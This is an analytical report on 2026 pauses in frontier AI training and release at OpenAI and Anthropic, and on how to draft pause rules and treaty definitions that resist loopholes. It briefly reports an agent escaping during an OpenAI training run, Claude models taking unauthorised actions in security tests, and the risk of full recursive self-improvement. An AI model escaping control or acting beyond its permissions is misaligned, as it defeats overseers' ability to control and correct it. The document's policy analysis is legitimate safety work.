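OpenAI also said that it would abandon the run in which the agent escaped and begin a new one with more alignment work, 北京商报 reported. A new reinforcement learning run can start from the same pre-trained model, in which case the company loses only the training done after pre-training.

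On 28 September, OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. It described full safety cases as a goal, so they were not a condition for resuming training on 1 October. OpenAI also delayed the release of a model called GPT-6.1 Astra that day. Beaumont quotes Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, which the company had to balance against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. This delay was separate from the training halt, because a company can stop training and still release finished models, or delay a release and keep training.

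### Anthropic's delays to training and release

Anthropic had also stopped some training in the summer, after Claude models took unauthorised actions during security tests. Nolan (2026) reported on 2 September that the company had paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks, while 北京商报 reported that it had paused "non-essential" training. If both describe the same pause, they differ greatly on its scope. Nearly everything a frontier company trains is unreleased, so Nolan's wording would cover almost all of its training. A pause on non-essential training lets managers continue whatever they consider essential.

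On 30 November Amodei announced three further measures: a delay in training, a pause in releases and a waiting period before Anthropic uses new models for some research.

Anthropic has delayed the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, by at least six weeks, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Delays Its Next AI Model* (2026). Lotz's *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and secure its weights, the parameters a thief could copy. No security incident prompted the delay. Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, said he would extend it if the company was "not satisfied with our safety and security progress by January".

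This delay covers a single pre-training run. Research continues during it, including work that could make the run more productive. Outsiders also cannot verify that the delay is six weeks, because the original start date appeared only in Anthropic's own plans. A company that was already running late could announce the same delay without giving anything up.

There is now some legal pressure against that sort of invention. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), and a listed company can face penalties for misleading investors about its product schedule.

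The pause in releases applies to models that already exist. Anthropic had stopped the "general release of new frontier models" until it improved its misuse classifiers, the automated filters that detect attempts to use a model for harm. Amodei set no date and published no score the classifiers must reach. Because the pause covers only "general" release, Anthropic could still release a model to selected customers. Separately, Anthropic had restricted its own staff's use of one frontier model while it did more testing.

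Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, quotes Amodei on releases but confuses the two measures, describing the six weeks as a delay in releasing a finished model. The mistake is easy to make because headlines about both measures said that Anthropic was delaying its latest model. But the two measures have very different effects. A pause in releases keeps a model from customers, but by itself it does not stop Anthropic's researchers from using that model to build the next one.

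Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, had criticised Anthropic over this in June. In comments reproduced by Willison (2026), he argued that if a company calls for a slowdown and has the best model, it should block its own organisation from using that model. Howard doesn't want a slowdown himself. He objected that Anthropic let its own researchers use its best model for frontier research, which he said moved the frontier forward and increased Anthropic's power over everyone else.

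### The 14-day promise, phrase by phrase

Anthropic's waiting period is a small step towards what Howard asked for. Häggström quotes the promise in full. For 14 days "after training" each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities", Anthropic will not "apply" the model to research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models".

The starting date is unclear because training has several stages. Suppose pre-training ends on 1 March and post-training on 30 April. If "training" means pre-training, the wait is over by the middle of March, when the raw model would still be a poor research assistant. If it means all training, the wait runs from 1 to 14 May and doesn't cover researchers' use of an unfinished copy in April, even though that copy might already be better than any older model.

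Even on the stricter reading, the 14-day wait would not delay a company that normally spends two weeks on safety tests before letting its staff use a new model, because it would pass during the tests.

The phrase "advances the frontier" does not define the frontier. If it means the best model from any company, Anthropic could train its strongest model yet a week after OpenAI released a slightly stronger one, and start using it the same day without waiting. Anthropic would have to wait if the frontier means its own best model. A general index might also miss a model whose main advance is in AI research, which is the kind the wait should cover.

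"Apply" clearly covers an engineer who asks the new model to write training code. It is less clear whether it covers use of the model's outputs. A safety team might have the model solve thousands of programming problems in its first week, to see whether it cheats. If another team trains a successor on those solutions in the third week, the model has contributed to the successor even though nobody applied it to capabilities research during the wait. Anthropic could also distil the new model into a small, cheap one for customers. That small model might not advance the frontier, in which case researchers could use it immediately.

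The words "aimed at" make the rule depend on purpose. Amodei mentions that AI companies have used models for years to speed up the mathematical operations on their chips and to write code for filtering data. An engineer doing such work could call it maintenance rather than research, or say the aim was to save money, though the work helps the next model either way. The judges in the whaling case dealt with similar words by asking whether a programme's design fitted its stated aims. No judge rules on Anthropic's promise, and the company does not have to state a project's aims in advance.

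Safety and security work is exempt, so Anthropic can use the new model for it from the first day. The exemption is sensible, since the company's best model may also be its best tool for finding weaknesses in its defences. But it raises the familiar problem of deciding which projects are really about safety.

Finally, Amodei called the wait "an experiment" and set no end date, so Anthropic could drop it after one model without breaking its word. Outside evaluators now work inside the company with access much like an employee's. Johnson names METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. They would be well placed to see whether researchers respected the wait, if Anthropic asked them to check.

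These are all gaps in the wording, and there is no public evidence that either company has used any of them. Even Häggström, who has little good to say about the plan, accuses Anthropic of promising too little, not of evading what it promised. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring about OpenAI's pauses, because outsiders could see so little of what happened during them. We can infer almost nothing from it about Anthropic's waiting period, because the promise was only five days old on 5 December and Anthropic may not have finished training a model that it applies to.

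### The 60 to 90 days proposed for law

Amodei wants the law to require a longer waiting period. He hopes it will prevent what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor without people understanding or taking part, and the successor then does the same. He thinks AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon.

His proposed rule also uses different words from Anthropic's promise:

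| | Anthropic's promise | Amodei's proposal for law |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 14 days | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which an agency could increase |
| Models covered | Each model that "advances the frontier of capabilities" | A frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" |
| Forbidden use | Research "aimed at improving" future AI models | Use "to enhance the capabilities of future frontier AI models" |

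The legal version is harder to get around in one respect. "Aimed at" refers to what researchers are trying to do, while "to enhance" can also refer to what their work achieves. But a court might read "to enhance" as referring only to purpose, so a final text would need to be clearer.

The legal version is weaker in two other respects. First, it has a threshold of "significantly greater capabilities", which Anthropic's promise lacks. A company could avoid it by improving its models in small steps, none of them significant by itself. Second, the proposal applies only to future *frontier* models. A company could immediately use its newest model to test training methods on small models, then apply the best methods to a large one after the wait. Amodei was only sketching an idea for legislators, and these faults would be easy to fix.

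The difference in length matters because each new model is the newest for only a short time. If a company finishes a frontier model every 90 days, a 14-day wait keeps its researchers from using the latest one about 16% of the time, and a 60-day wait does so two-thirds of the time. With a 90-day wait, they would always be using the previous model.

### How much time the measures might buy

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress to estimate how long each measure would delay two milestones. The first is an AI that matches the best human researchers and fully automates AI research. The second is an AI that could do nearly all white-collar work.

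| Waiting period | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

Each figure is the median of a wide range of simulated outcomes, and Lifland stresses that the uncertainty is high. The later milestone is delayed by nearly twice the length of the wait. This is plausible because a lab whose AI assistants are always out of date loses more time with each generation once AI does most of the research.

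Lifland assumes that the 60-to-90-day rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, an assumption he calls generous. He also assumes that the 14-day wait stays in force while AI takes over AI research. The estimates therefore leave out most of the gaps described above. The delays would be shorter if small improvements escaped the rule or researchers could use unfinished copies.

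The six-week delay in pre-training achieves much less. In Lifland's model, it delays the arrival of dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is a slight underestimate. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. They can both be right, because a six-week delay could lose Anthropic customers and prestige while hardly slowing its research.

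### Häggström's objection and the case for starting small

Häggström calculates how much time the 14-day wait could buy if everything went as well as possible. He supposes that there will be six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop its AI, and that nothing at all advances during each wait:

6 × 14 = 84 days

That is less than three months before what he expects to be a catastrophe. He suspects that six generations is far too many. His other assumption is also generous, because researchers would keep working with the previous model during each wait. Lifland's estimate of two to four weeks accounts for that work, though it is for the time to different milestones.

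Häggström also objects that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for everyone but will not adopt them alone. Häggström argues that a company that believes it may be on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay doing so, whatever its competitors do. However, a company that waits alone may fall behind others that care less about safety and lose influence over them. Amodei relies on that influence. He says that when Anthropic adopts a responsible practice that helps it recruit, other companies tend to copy it.

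Lifland wants a much longer slowdown too, and would pause AI research as soon as possible while the United States sought an agreement with China. He still considers the 14-day wait worthwhile, partly because its effect is "non-negligible" and partly because it lets a company practise. That practice could be quite valuable, because Anthropic will have to pick a date on which training ended, decide whether the model counts and keep some researchers away from it while others use it for safety work. Mistakes made during a 14-day wait would do fairly little harm, but other companies and legislators will learn from them only if Anthropic publishes what it decided.

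## How to write definitions that are harder to exploit

If legislators turn a promise like Anthropic's into law, the companies it covers may want to get around it. People who draft tax laws, arms treaties and environmental agreements have long had this problem and have several ways of dealing with it. Each closes some gaps but has a drawback, usually delay, expense or the loss of useful work.

### A precise rule or a broad standard

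A speed limit of 100 kilometres an hour is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard, and a driver may learn what it means only when a court decides the case. The legal scholar Kaplow (1992) argued in *Rules Versus Standards* that a rule usually takes more work to write, because lawmakers must decide its content in advance. A standard usually takes more work to use, because every judge and everyone who wants to comply must work out what it requires. A rule is therefore better when many people will do similar things, and a standard is better when cases are rare and varied.

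Suppose a numerical limit on AI training costs $10 million to write and $10,000 to apply to each training run. A ban on "unreasonably dangerous" training costs only $1 million to write but $100,000 to apply each time. The two cost the same at 100 runs:

10,000,000 + 10,000 × 100 = 1,000,000 + 100,000 × 100

At 50 such runs a year, a rule that lasts five years costs $12.5 million, compared with $26 million for the standard over the same period. If new training methods make the rule useless after one year, the rule costs $10.5 million and the standard $6 million. Standards are therefore the better choice when technology changes quickly.

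It also favours rules, for a different reason. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to obey a law if they can easily find out what it requires, and courts work out much of a standard's content after people have acted. If a court decides in 2029 that a model from 2027 was unreasonably dangerous, the model will have existed for two years. Old judgments will also be a poor guide in a field where the methods change every year. And an AI company knows far better than a judge what a more cautious project would have cost, so it can exaggerate that cost when arguing about what was reasonable.

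Drafters can use a numerical threshold for most cases and a standard for the cases it misses. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* similarly recommends using a compute threshold only to select models for closer examination, not to decide whether they are dangerous.

### Banning everything that is not on a list

A law that forbids a whole kind of activity and lists the exceptions suits AI better than one that lists each thing it forbids. Companies employ many researchers to invent new methods, and a new method would be legal under a list of prohibitions until someone added it, but illegal under the broader ban until someone exempted it.

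American law has treated nuclear secrets this way since the Atomic Energy Act of 1946. All data on making atomic weapons are restricted unless the government decides that publishing them would do no harm. A private researcher can therefore create a secret by accident. Nobody has settled whether this is constitutional. In 1979 the government sued to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but dropped the case before the Supreme Court could rule.

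MIRI's draft treaty, by Scher and colleagues, applies the idea to training methods. Any run above 10²² FLOP may use only techniques on an approved list. This restriction covers the model's design, the selection and generation of data, the training algorithm and how developers divide the work among chips. Inspectors check compliance by reading the training code, and any unlisted method they find is also evidence of forbidden research. The draft also removes one argument about purpose, since unauthorised development above its limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence".

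The main drawback is that every improvement has to wait for approval, including those that make models safer. To reduce these delays, the draft lets the treaty's technical body approve small changes in advance and make exceptions for work such as safety testing, self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

Whoever writes the list of approved methods also has to decide how specific to make it. A company can use an entry as broad as "reinforcement learning" to cover a radically new method, but if the list only covers particular pieces of code, engineers will need permission for almost everything.

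A ban has to be broad enough to cover kinds of AI that nobody has thought of yet. Scher and colleagues worry that banning only machine learning would encourage researchers to develop other kinds of AI that the definition doesn't cover. They therefore define AI broadly, but concede that the definition is "possibly too broad" because it might include spellcheckers.

### Limiting exempt work by type and quantity

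The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, prohibits toxic chemicals by default and allows them only for four kinds of purpose, as The Trench's *What is a chemical weapon?* explains. These are peaceful uses such as industry, farming and medicine; protection against toxic chemicals; military uses that do not depend on a chemical's toxicity; and law enforcement. The negotiators chose this approach, known as the general purpose criterion, because a list of banned poisons would have missed newly invented ones, and a ban on every toxic chemical would have covered many that industry uses.

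However, a stated purpose is not enough, because the exemption applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". *What is a Chemical Weapon?*, a guide by the OPCW, which oversees the convention, calls this the principle of consistency. For a waterworks that uses two tonnes of chlorine a week, storing ten tonnes would fit its purpose, but storing a thousand would need further justification, whatever purpose the manager gave. The judges in the whaling case reasoned similarly when they asked whether Japan's research aims could explain the number of whales.

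The convention also covers the parts of a weapon "together or separately", so a government cannot escape it by storing a chemical in one building and the shells in another. A pause could treat the parts of a divided training project the same way.

The Chemical Weapons Convention also separates what is illegal from what inspectors routinely check. Its three lists, called schedules, name the chemicals that need the most attention, but the text states that they do not define chemical weapons. An AI agreement could likewise use a FLOP threshold to decide which projects to inspect without making everything below it legal.

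Chlorine shows the limits of this approach. Companies produce more than 55 million tonnes of it a year, and The Trench considers any inspection system impossible at that volume. Chlorine is on none of the schedules, but it becomes a chemical weapon when someone uses it to hurt people. The definition therefore lets other governments condemn an attack but does little to prevent one. Even the condemnation is open to dispute, because Russia tends to emphasise the schedules over the general criterion.

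Quantities would also be harder to judge in AI. Engineers know how much chlorine a town's water needs, but nobody knows how much computation an AI safety problem will take to solve. A reviewer could reject an absurd request, such as one for a new frontier model when the study needs only an old one. But the reviewer would have little basis for choosing between two plausible plans, even if one were ten times the size of the other.

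### Clauses against circumvention

American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000, so some customers used to deposit $9,000 at a time. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split deposits in order to avoid the report, even if the money was honestly earned. Prosecutors no longer had to find a deposit above the limit, but they had to show why the customer had stayed below it.

The law also caught people it was not aimed at. The tax agency used it to seize the bank accounts of small businesses that regularly deposited cash takings, although nobody had accused them of any other crime. In 2014, after public criticism, the agency said it would generally stop such seizures when the money came from a legal source.

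MIRI's draft contains several clauses of this kind. Governments may not break up, hide or reassign a cluster of AI chips so that it no longer meets the definition of a cluster. Owners of small unmonitored sets of chips may not rotate them among sites to defeat monitoring. The draft also forbids governments from funding, hosting, teaching or supplying prohibited research. Scher and colleagues give the example of a company in one country that hires someone in a second country to operate chips in a third. Each of the three governments would be responsible for stopping the part in its own country.

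A definition can restrict research by its purpose or by its effect. MIRI's draft would restrict research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the computing thresholds, but a laboratory could claim that it developed its method to save money. The draft would therefore also restrict decentralised training methods that would allow superintelligence to be developed outside monitored facilities, whatever their purpose. Wording based on effect is harder to evade but covers more innocent work.

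A compromise is to ask whether an arrangement would make sense without the rule. A company may have good reasons to train a model in several stages as new data arrive, but it would struggle to explain ten runs that each stop 1% below the limit.

### Changing the numbers quickly

A country normally has to ratify a change to a treaty before the change binds it, which can take years. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which limits chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a faster procedure called adjustment. Member countries can use it to change the size and timing of cuts in chemicals that the treaty already covers.

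Countries must receive a proposal at least six months before the meeting that votes on it. They first try to reach consensus, but if that fails, they can decide by a two-thirds majority, according to the treaty text published by METI, Japan's trade ministry. The decision then binds every member, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice, according to the International Environmental Agreements Database's *Adjustments to Annex E of The Montreal Protocol*.

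The voting rule protects large groups from being overruled. At first, the countries in the majority also had to account for at least half of the members' total consumption of the chemicals. An amendment reproduced by UNEP, the UN's environment agency, replaced this requirement with separate majorities among developing countries and among the rest. An AI treaty might require a majority of both the countries that have frontier AI companies and those that do not.

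The procedure has worked repeatedly. United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) gives the dates for one round, which members adopted on 7 December 1995 and which took effect on 5 August 1996. With the six months' notice before the meeting, the whole process took at least 14 months. That was fast for a treaty but would be slow for AI. If the computation needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, as Scher and colleagues assume, then over 14 months it falls by a factor of

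3^(14/12) ≈ 3.6

The emergency changes in MIRI's draft are faster, since the computation needed would fall by only about 9% during the 30 days they last. But either the United States or China could block a lasting change, whereas the Montreal Protocol gives no single country a veto.

The ozone treaty's members cannot use an adjustment to control a new chemical. They need a formal amendment, like the one from 1999 that added bromochloromethane, according to *Amendments to the Montreal Protocol*. Under the same rule, members of an AI pause could use an adjustment to lower a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP but not to replace FLOP with perplexity.

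Enforcement also limits how far a threshold can fall. Koopmanschap and Barten define an "enforcement breaking point" as the level at which a policy stops working. They expect inspectors to manage to watch declared sites and track new chips even at quite low thresholds, but they expect the search for hidden chips to fail first. They cite Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to their owners but identified the buildings that house only 15% of them. Epoch AI looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Still, a technical body could easily set a limit lower than anyone can enforce.

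### Rulings before the work starts

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) will tell a company, for a fee, how tax law applies to a deal it is planning. The answer binds the IRS as long as the company described the facts fully and correctly. Companies ask so they can learn about problems before the deal and avoid penalties later.

MIRI's draft requires such rulings for the larger training runs it allows, and the applicant must submit the training code and data and an estimate of the computation. For research, a division of the technical body would answer questions from scientists and companies about where the boundaries lie. Scher and colleagues compare this division to the US agency that decides which nuclear information is secret.

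Advance rulings from an outside body address a conflict of interest that better wording cannot remove. Anthropic itself decides whether a new model "advances the frontier", and it has to decide when it most wants to use the model. An outside body does not have that interest, although it may have others.

The reviewers need access to confidential information, enough skill to notice what an application leaves out, and a deadline, with a rule about what happens if they miss it. An overworked office will approve projects it hasn't reviewed if silence counts as approval, and effectively ban them if silence counts as refusal. Publishing the rulings helps because they gradually turn a vague standard into known answers that every company can use.

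### One clause rewritten

All of these techniques can go into one short text. Here is an invented clause of the kind a legislature might adopt in a hurry:

> No company may begin a training run above 10²⁴ FLOP during the pause, except for safety research.

A more careful version might read:

> 1. Nobody may train an AI model, or train an existing model further, except under paragraph 2 or 3.
> 2. Training may go ahead if it uses only methods on the Board's public list, and if all the training behind the model's parameters, whenever and wherever it took place, totals no more than 10²⁴ FLOP.
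> 3. Training for safety research may exceed that total if the type of model and the amount of computation fit the project's stated aims.
> 4. If an arrangement would make little sense without this clause, the Board must treat its parts as one.
> 5. The Board may change the list or lower the total with 30 days' notice. A lower total lapses after six months unless the member governments approve it. Only the member governments may raise the total.
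> 6. A company may not train above 10²² FLOP until the Board has ruled in writing that the plan complies. The Board must answer within 30 days and publish its reasons, leaving out trade secrets.

Suppose a company wants to train a model with 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and says it will use the model to study deception. Under the first text, calling the work "safety" research might be enough to permit the training run, whereas the second requires the company to explain in advance why a smaller or older model would not be adequate.

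Another company has ten subsidiaries each train a model with 9 × 10²³ FLOP, then merges the models. The first text allows this because no run exceeds the limit. Under the second, the merged model counts as 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

The new text sets a precise limit in paragraph 2 and looser standards in paragraphs 3 and 4, which the Board's rulings would gradually clarify. But because today's frontier models are already far above 10²⁴ FLOP, the text would also stop their owners from retraining them, even to fix a dangerous flaw, unless the Board accepted the repair as safety research. MIRI's draft avoids this problem by setting a separate limit for post-training, but a company could use that allowance to make its model more capable.

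The clause covers only training, which still leaves a large gap. A company could take a model it finished before the pause, connect it to better tools and let it use a thousand times more computation on each problem. Paragraph 1 would not apply because the parameters would stay the same. Paragraph 4 would not apply either, because the company has an obvious commercial reason to improve its service.

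MIRI's draft has the same gap. Its restrictions on methods leave out prompting and other methods that don't change a trained model's parameters. Scher and colleagues explain that it is much easier for inspectors to check that nobody is creating a new AI than to check that an existing one is not doing dangerous work. They accepted the gap partly because the models of August 2025 did not seem capable enough to greatly speed up the creation of superintelligence. That judgement is now outdated. By September 2026, Amodei was calling for a slowdown partly because AI was doing more of the work of building its successors.

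### Companies that obey the spirit and companies that use the gaps

A company that takes a pause seriously will stop doing things that the text arguably allows. A less scrupulous rival will keep doing them and may gain customers, staff and influence. If so, a pause with loopholes could do more harm than no pause, because it would put the companies least suited to lead ahead of the rest.

Gaps in a definition are more serious for AI than for fishing. A fishing ban with a gap still saves fish, because what matters is the total catch. The danger from AI depends largely on the most capable model anyone has, so one company that uses a gap can undo much of the benefit of the others' restraint. Scher and colleagues make a similar argument about countries. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If both countries paused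 but did not enforce the pause elsewhere, it might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

But those estimates also show that the effort would not be wasted. If the leader stops, the frontier stays where it is until a follower arrives, and using a loophole usually takes the follower some time or money. Without any rule, the careful company would still face the same rival, working under fewer limits.

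The objection is strongest against vague wording. If a rule tells companies to avoid "unreasonable" risks, a cautious company's lawyers will rule out far more than a bold company's lawyers will. A numerical limit applies equally to both companies. Published rulings do too, because a careful company can ask about a gap and the Board's answer applies to everyone. The Board either closes the gap or confirms that the careful company may also use it.

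### Useful work and the power of officials

Most of these techniques make the ban broader and give officials more to decide, which can restrict useful work. The American suspension of risky biology, for example, stopped work on tuberculosis. Scher and colleagues cite American export controls on cryptography as a precedent for restricting research, but those controls also illustrate this risk. Until 1996, the government classed strong encryption, which now protects ordinary banking and shopping, as a military item.

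Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is "normally a bad idea". Their restrictions would exempt work on specific applications such as drug discovery or climate modelling, and they hope the damage outside AI would be negligible. Within AI, they expect the restrictions to be fairly broad. Governments could interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors inside some organisations.

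They also respond to the charge that their plan would help authoritarian governments. They argue that the current course is worse, because a superintelligence that obeyed its makers could give between one and ten people unrivalled power. That is a fair reply if superintelligence is close, but it does little to address abuses such as an official refusing a hospital's diagnostic model for no good reason, or an American inspector blocking a Chinese company's plans in order to help a competitor. The draft's articles on training do not require inspectors to give reasons for a refusal.

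Deadlines, published reasons and a right of appeal would reduce this danger without weakening the pause much. A narrower ban would reduce it further but let through more of the dangerous work. How broad the ban should be depends on how much harm one missed project could do. Stopping many harmless projects is reasonable if a single secret one could kill everyone, but not if the likely harm is a few more months of risky products.

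### Strict terms and the right to leave

Japan left the whaling treaty after decades of arguing for an exception, and a government that finds an AI pause too strict could do the same. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) considers how such an agreement should end and when members should be able to leave. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China have signed, and that none of them can switch off another's chips. A government would then comply mainly to protect its reputation. Finke argues that governments are more likely to break the agreement if its terms leave them too little control over their own affairs.

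Finke's proposed remedy is to let a government withdraw legally in extraordinary circumstances, with four months' notice. The four months are based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement has just obtained enough chips to match the leaders and is starting to build a data centre. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, so members would have time to respond. Four months is fairly short, since about seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study had longer notice periods.

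An exit clause also affects how well the other repairs work. Suppose an AI treaty copied the Montreal Protocol's six-month delay before a new limit takes effect, which makes the treaty easier to agree to. A government that lost the vote on a limit could give four months' notice and leave before the limit applied to it. If new limits took effect after 30 days, as in the rewritten clause, the government would have to obey the limit for about three months before leaving.

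Withdrawal clauses can cause trouble too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member withdraw if it explains what "extraordinary events" have forced it to leave. The meaning of that phrase came into dispute when North Korea announced its withdrawal, which the United Nations does not recognise as legitimate.

A government is less likely to leave an agreement if it can see how the restrictions will end. Finke reviewed major treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons and the environment and found none that named conditions under which the whole treaty would lapse. For AI, Finke recommends a pause of fixed length, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for relaxing the restrictions. Members could agree to the pause now without first agreeing on what would make AI safe.

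The conditions for ending a pause would need as much care as the original ban. A fixed date is easy to check but has no connection to safety, and companies could spend the last months preparing to race ahead. A condition such as "once experts agree that the risk is low" is closer to what matters but harder to verify. Finke expects companies with money at stake to work hard to meet the condition as written, regardless of its intent, and expects that others may try to prolong the pause after it is no longer necessary. Even so, Finke ranks accuracy above verifiability. That ranking is risky when the parties distrust one another, because if nobody can verify whether a condition has been met, any government that wants to resume training can claim that it has been.
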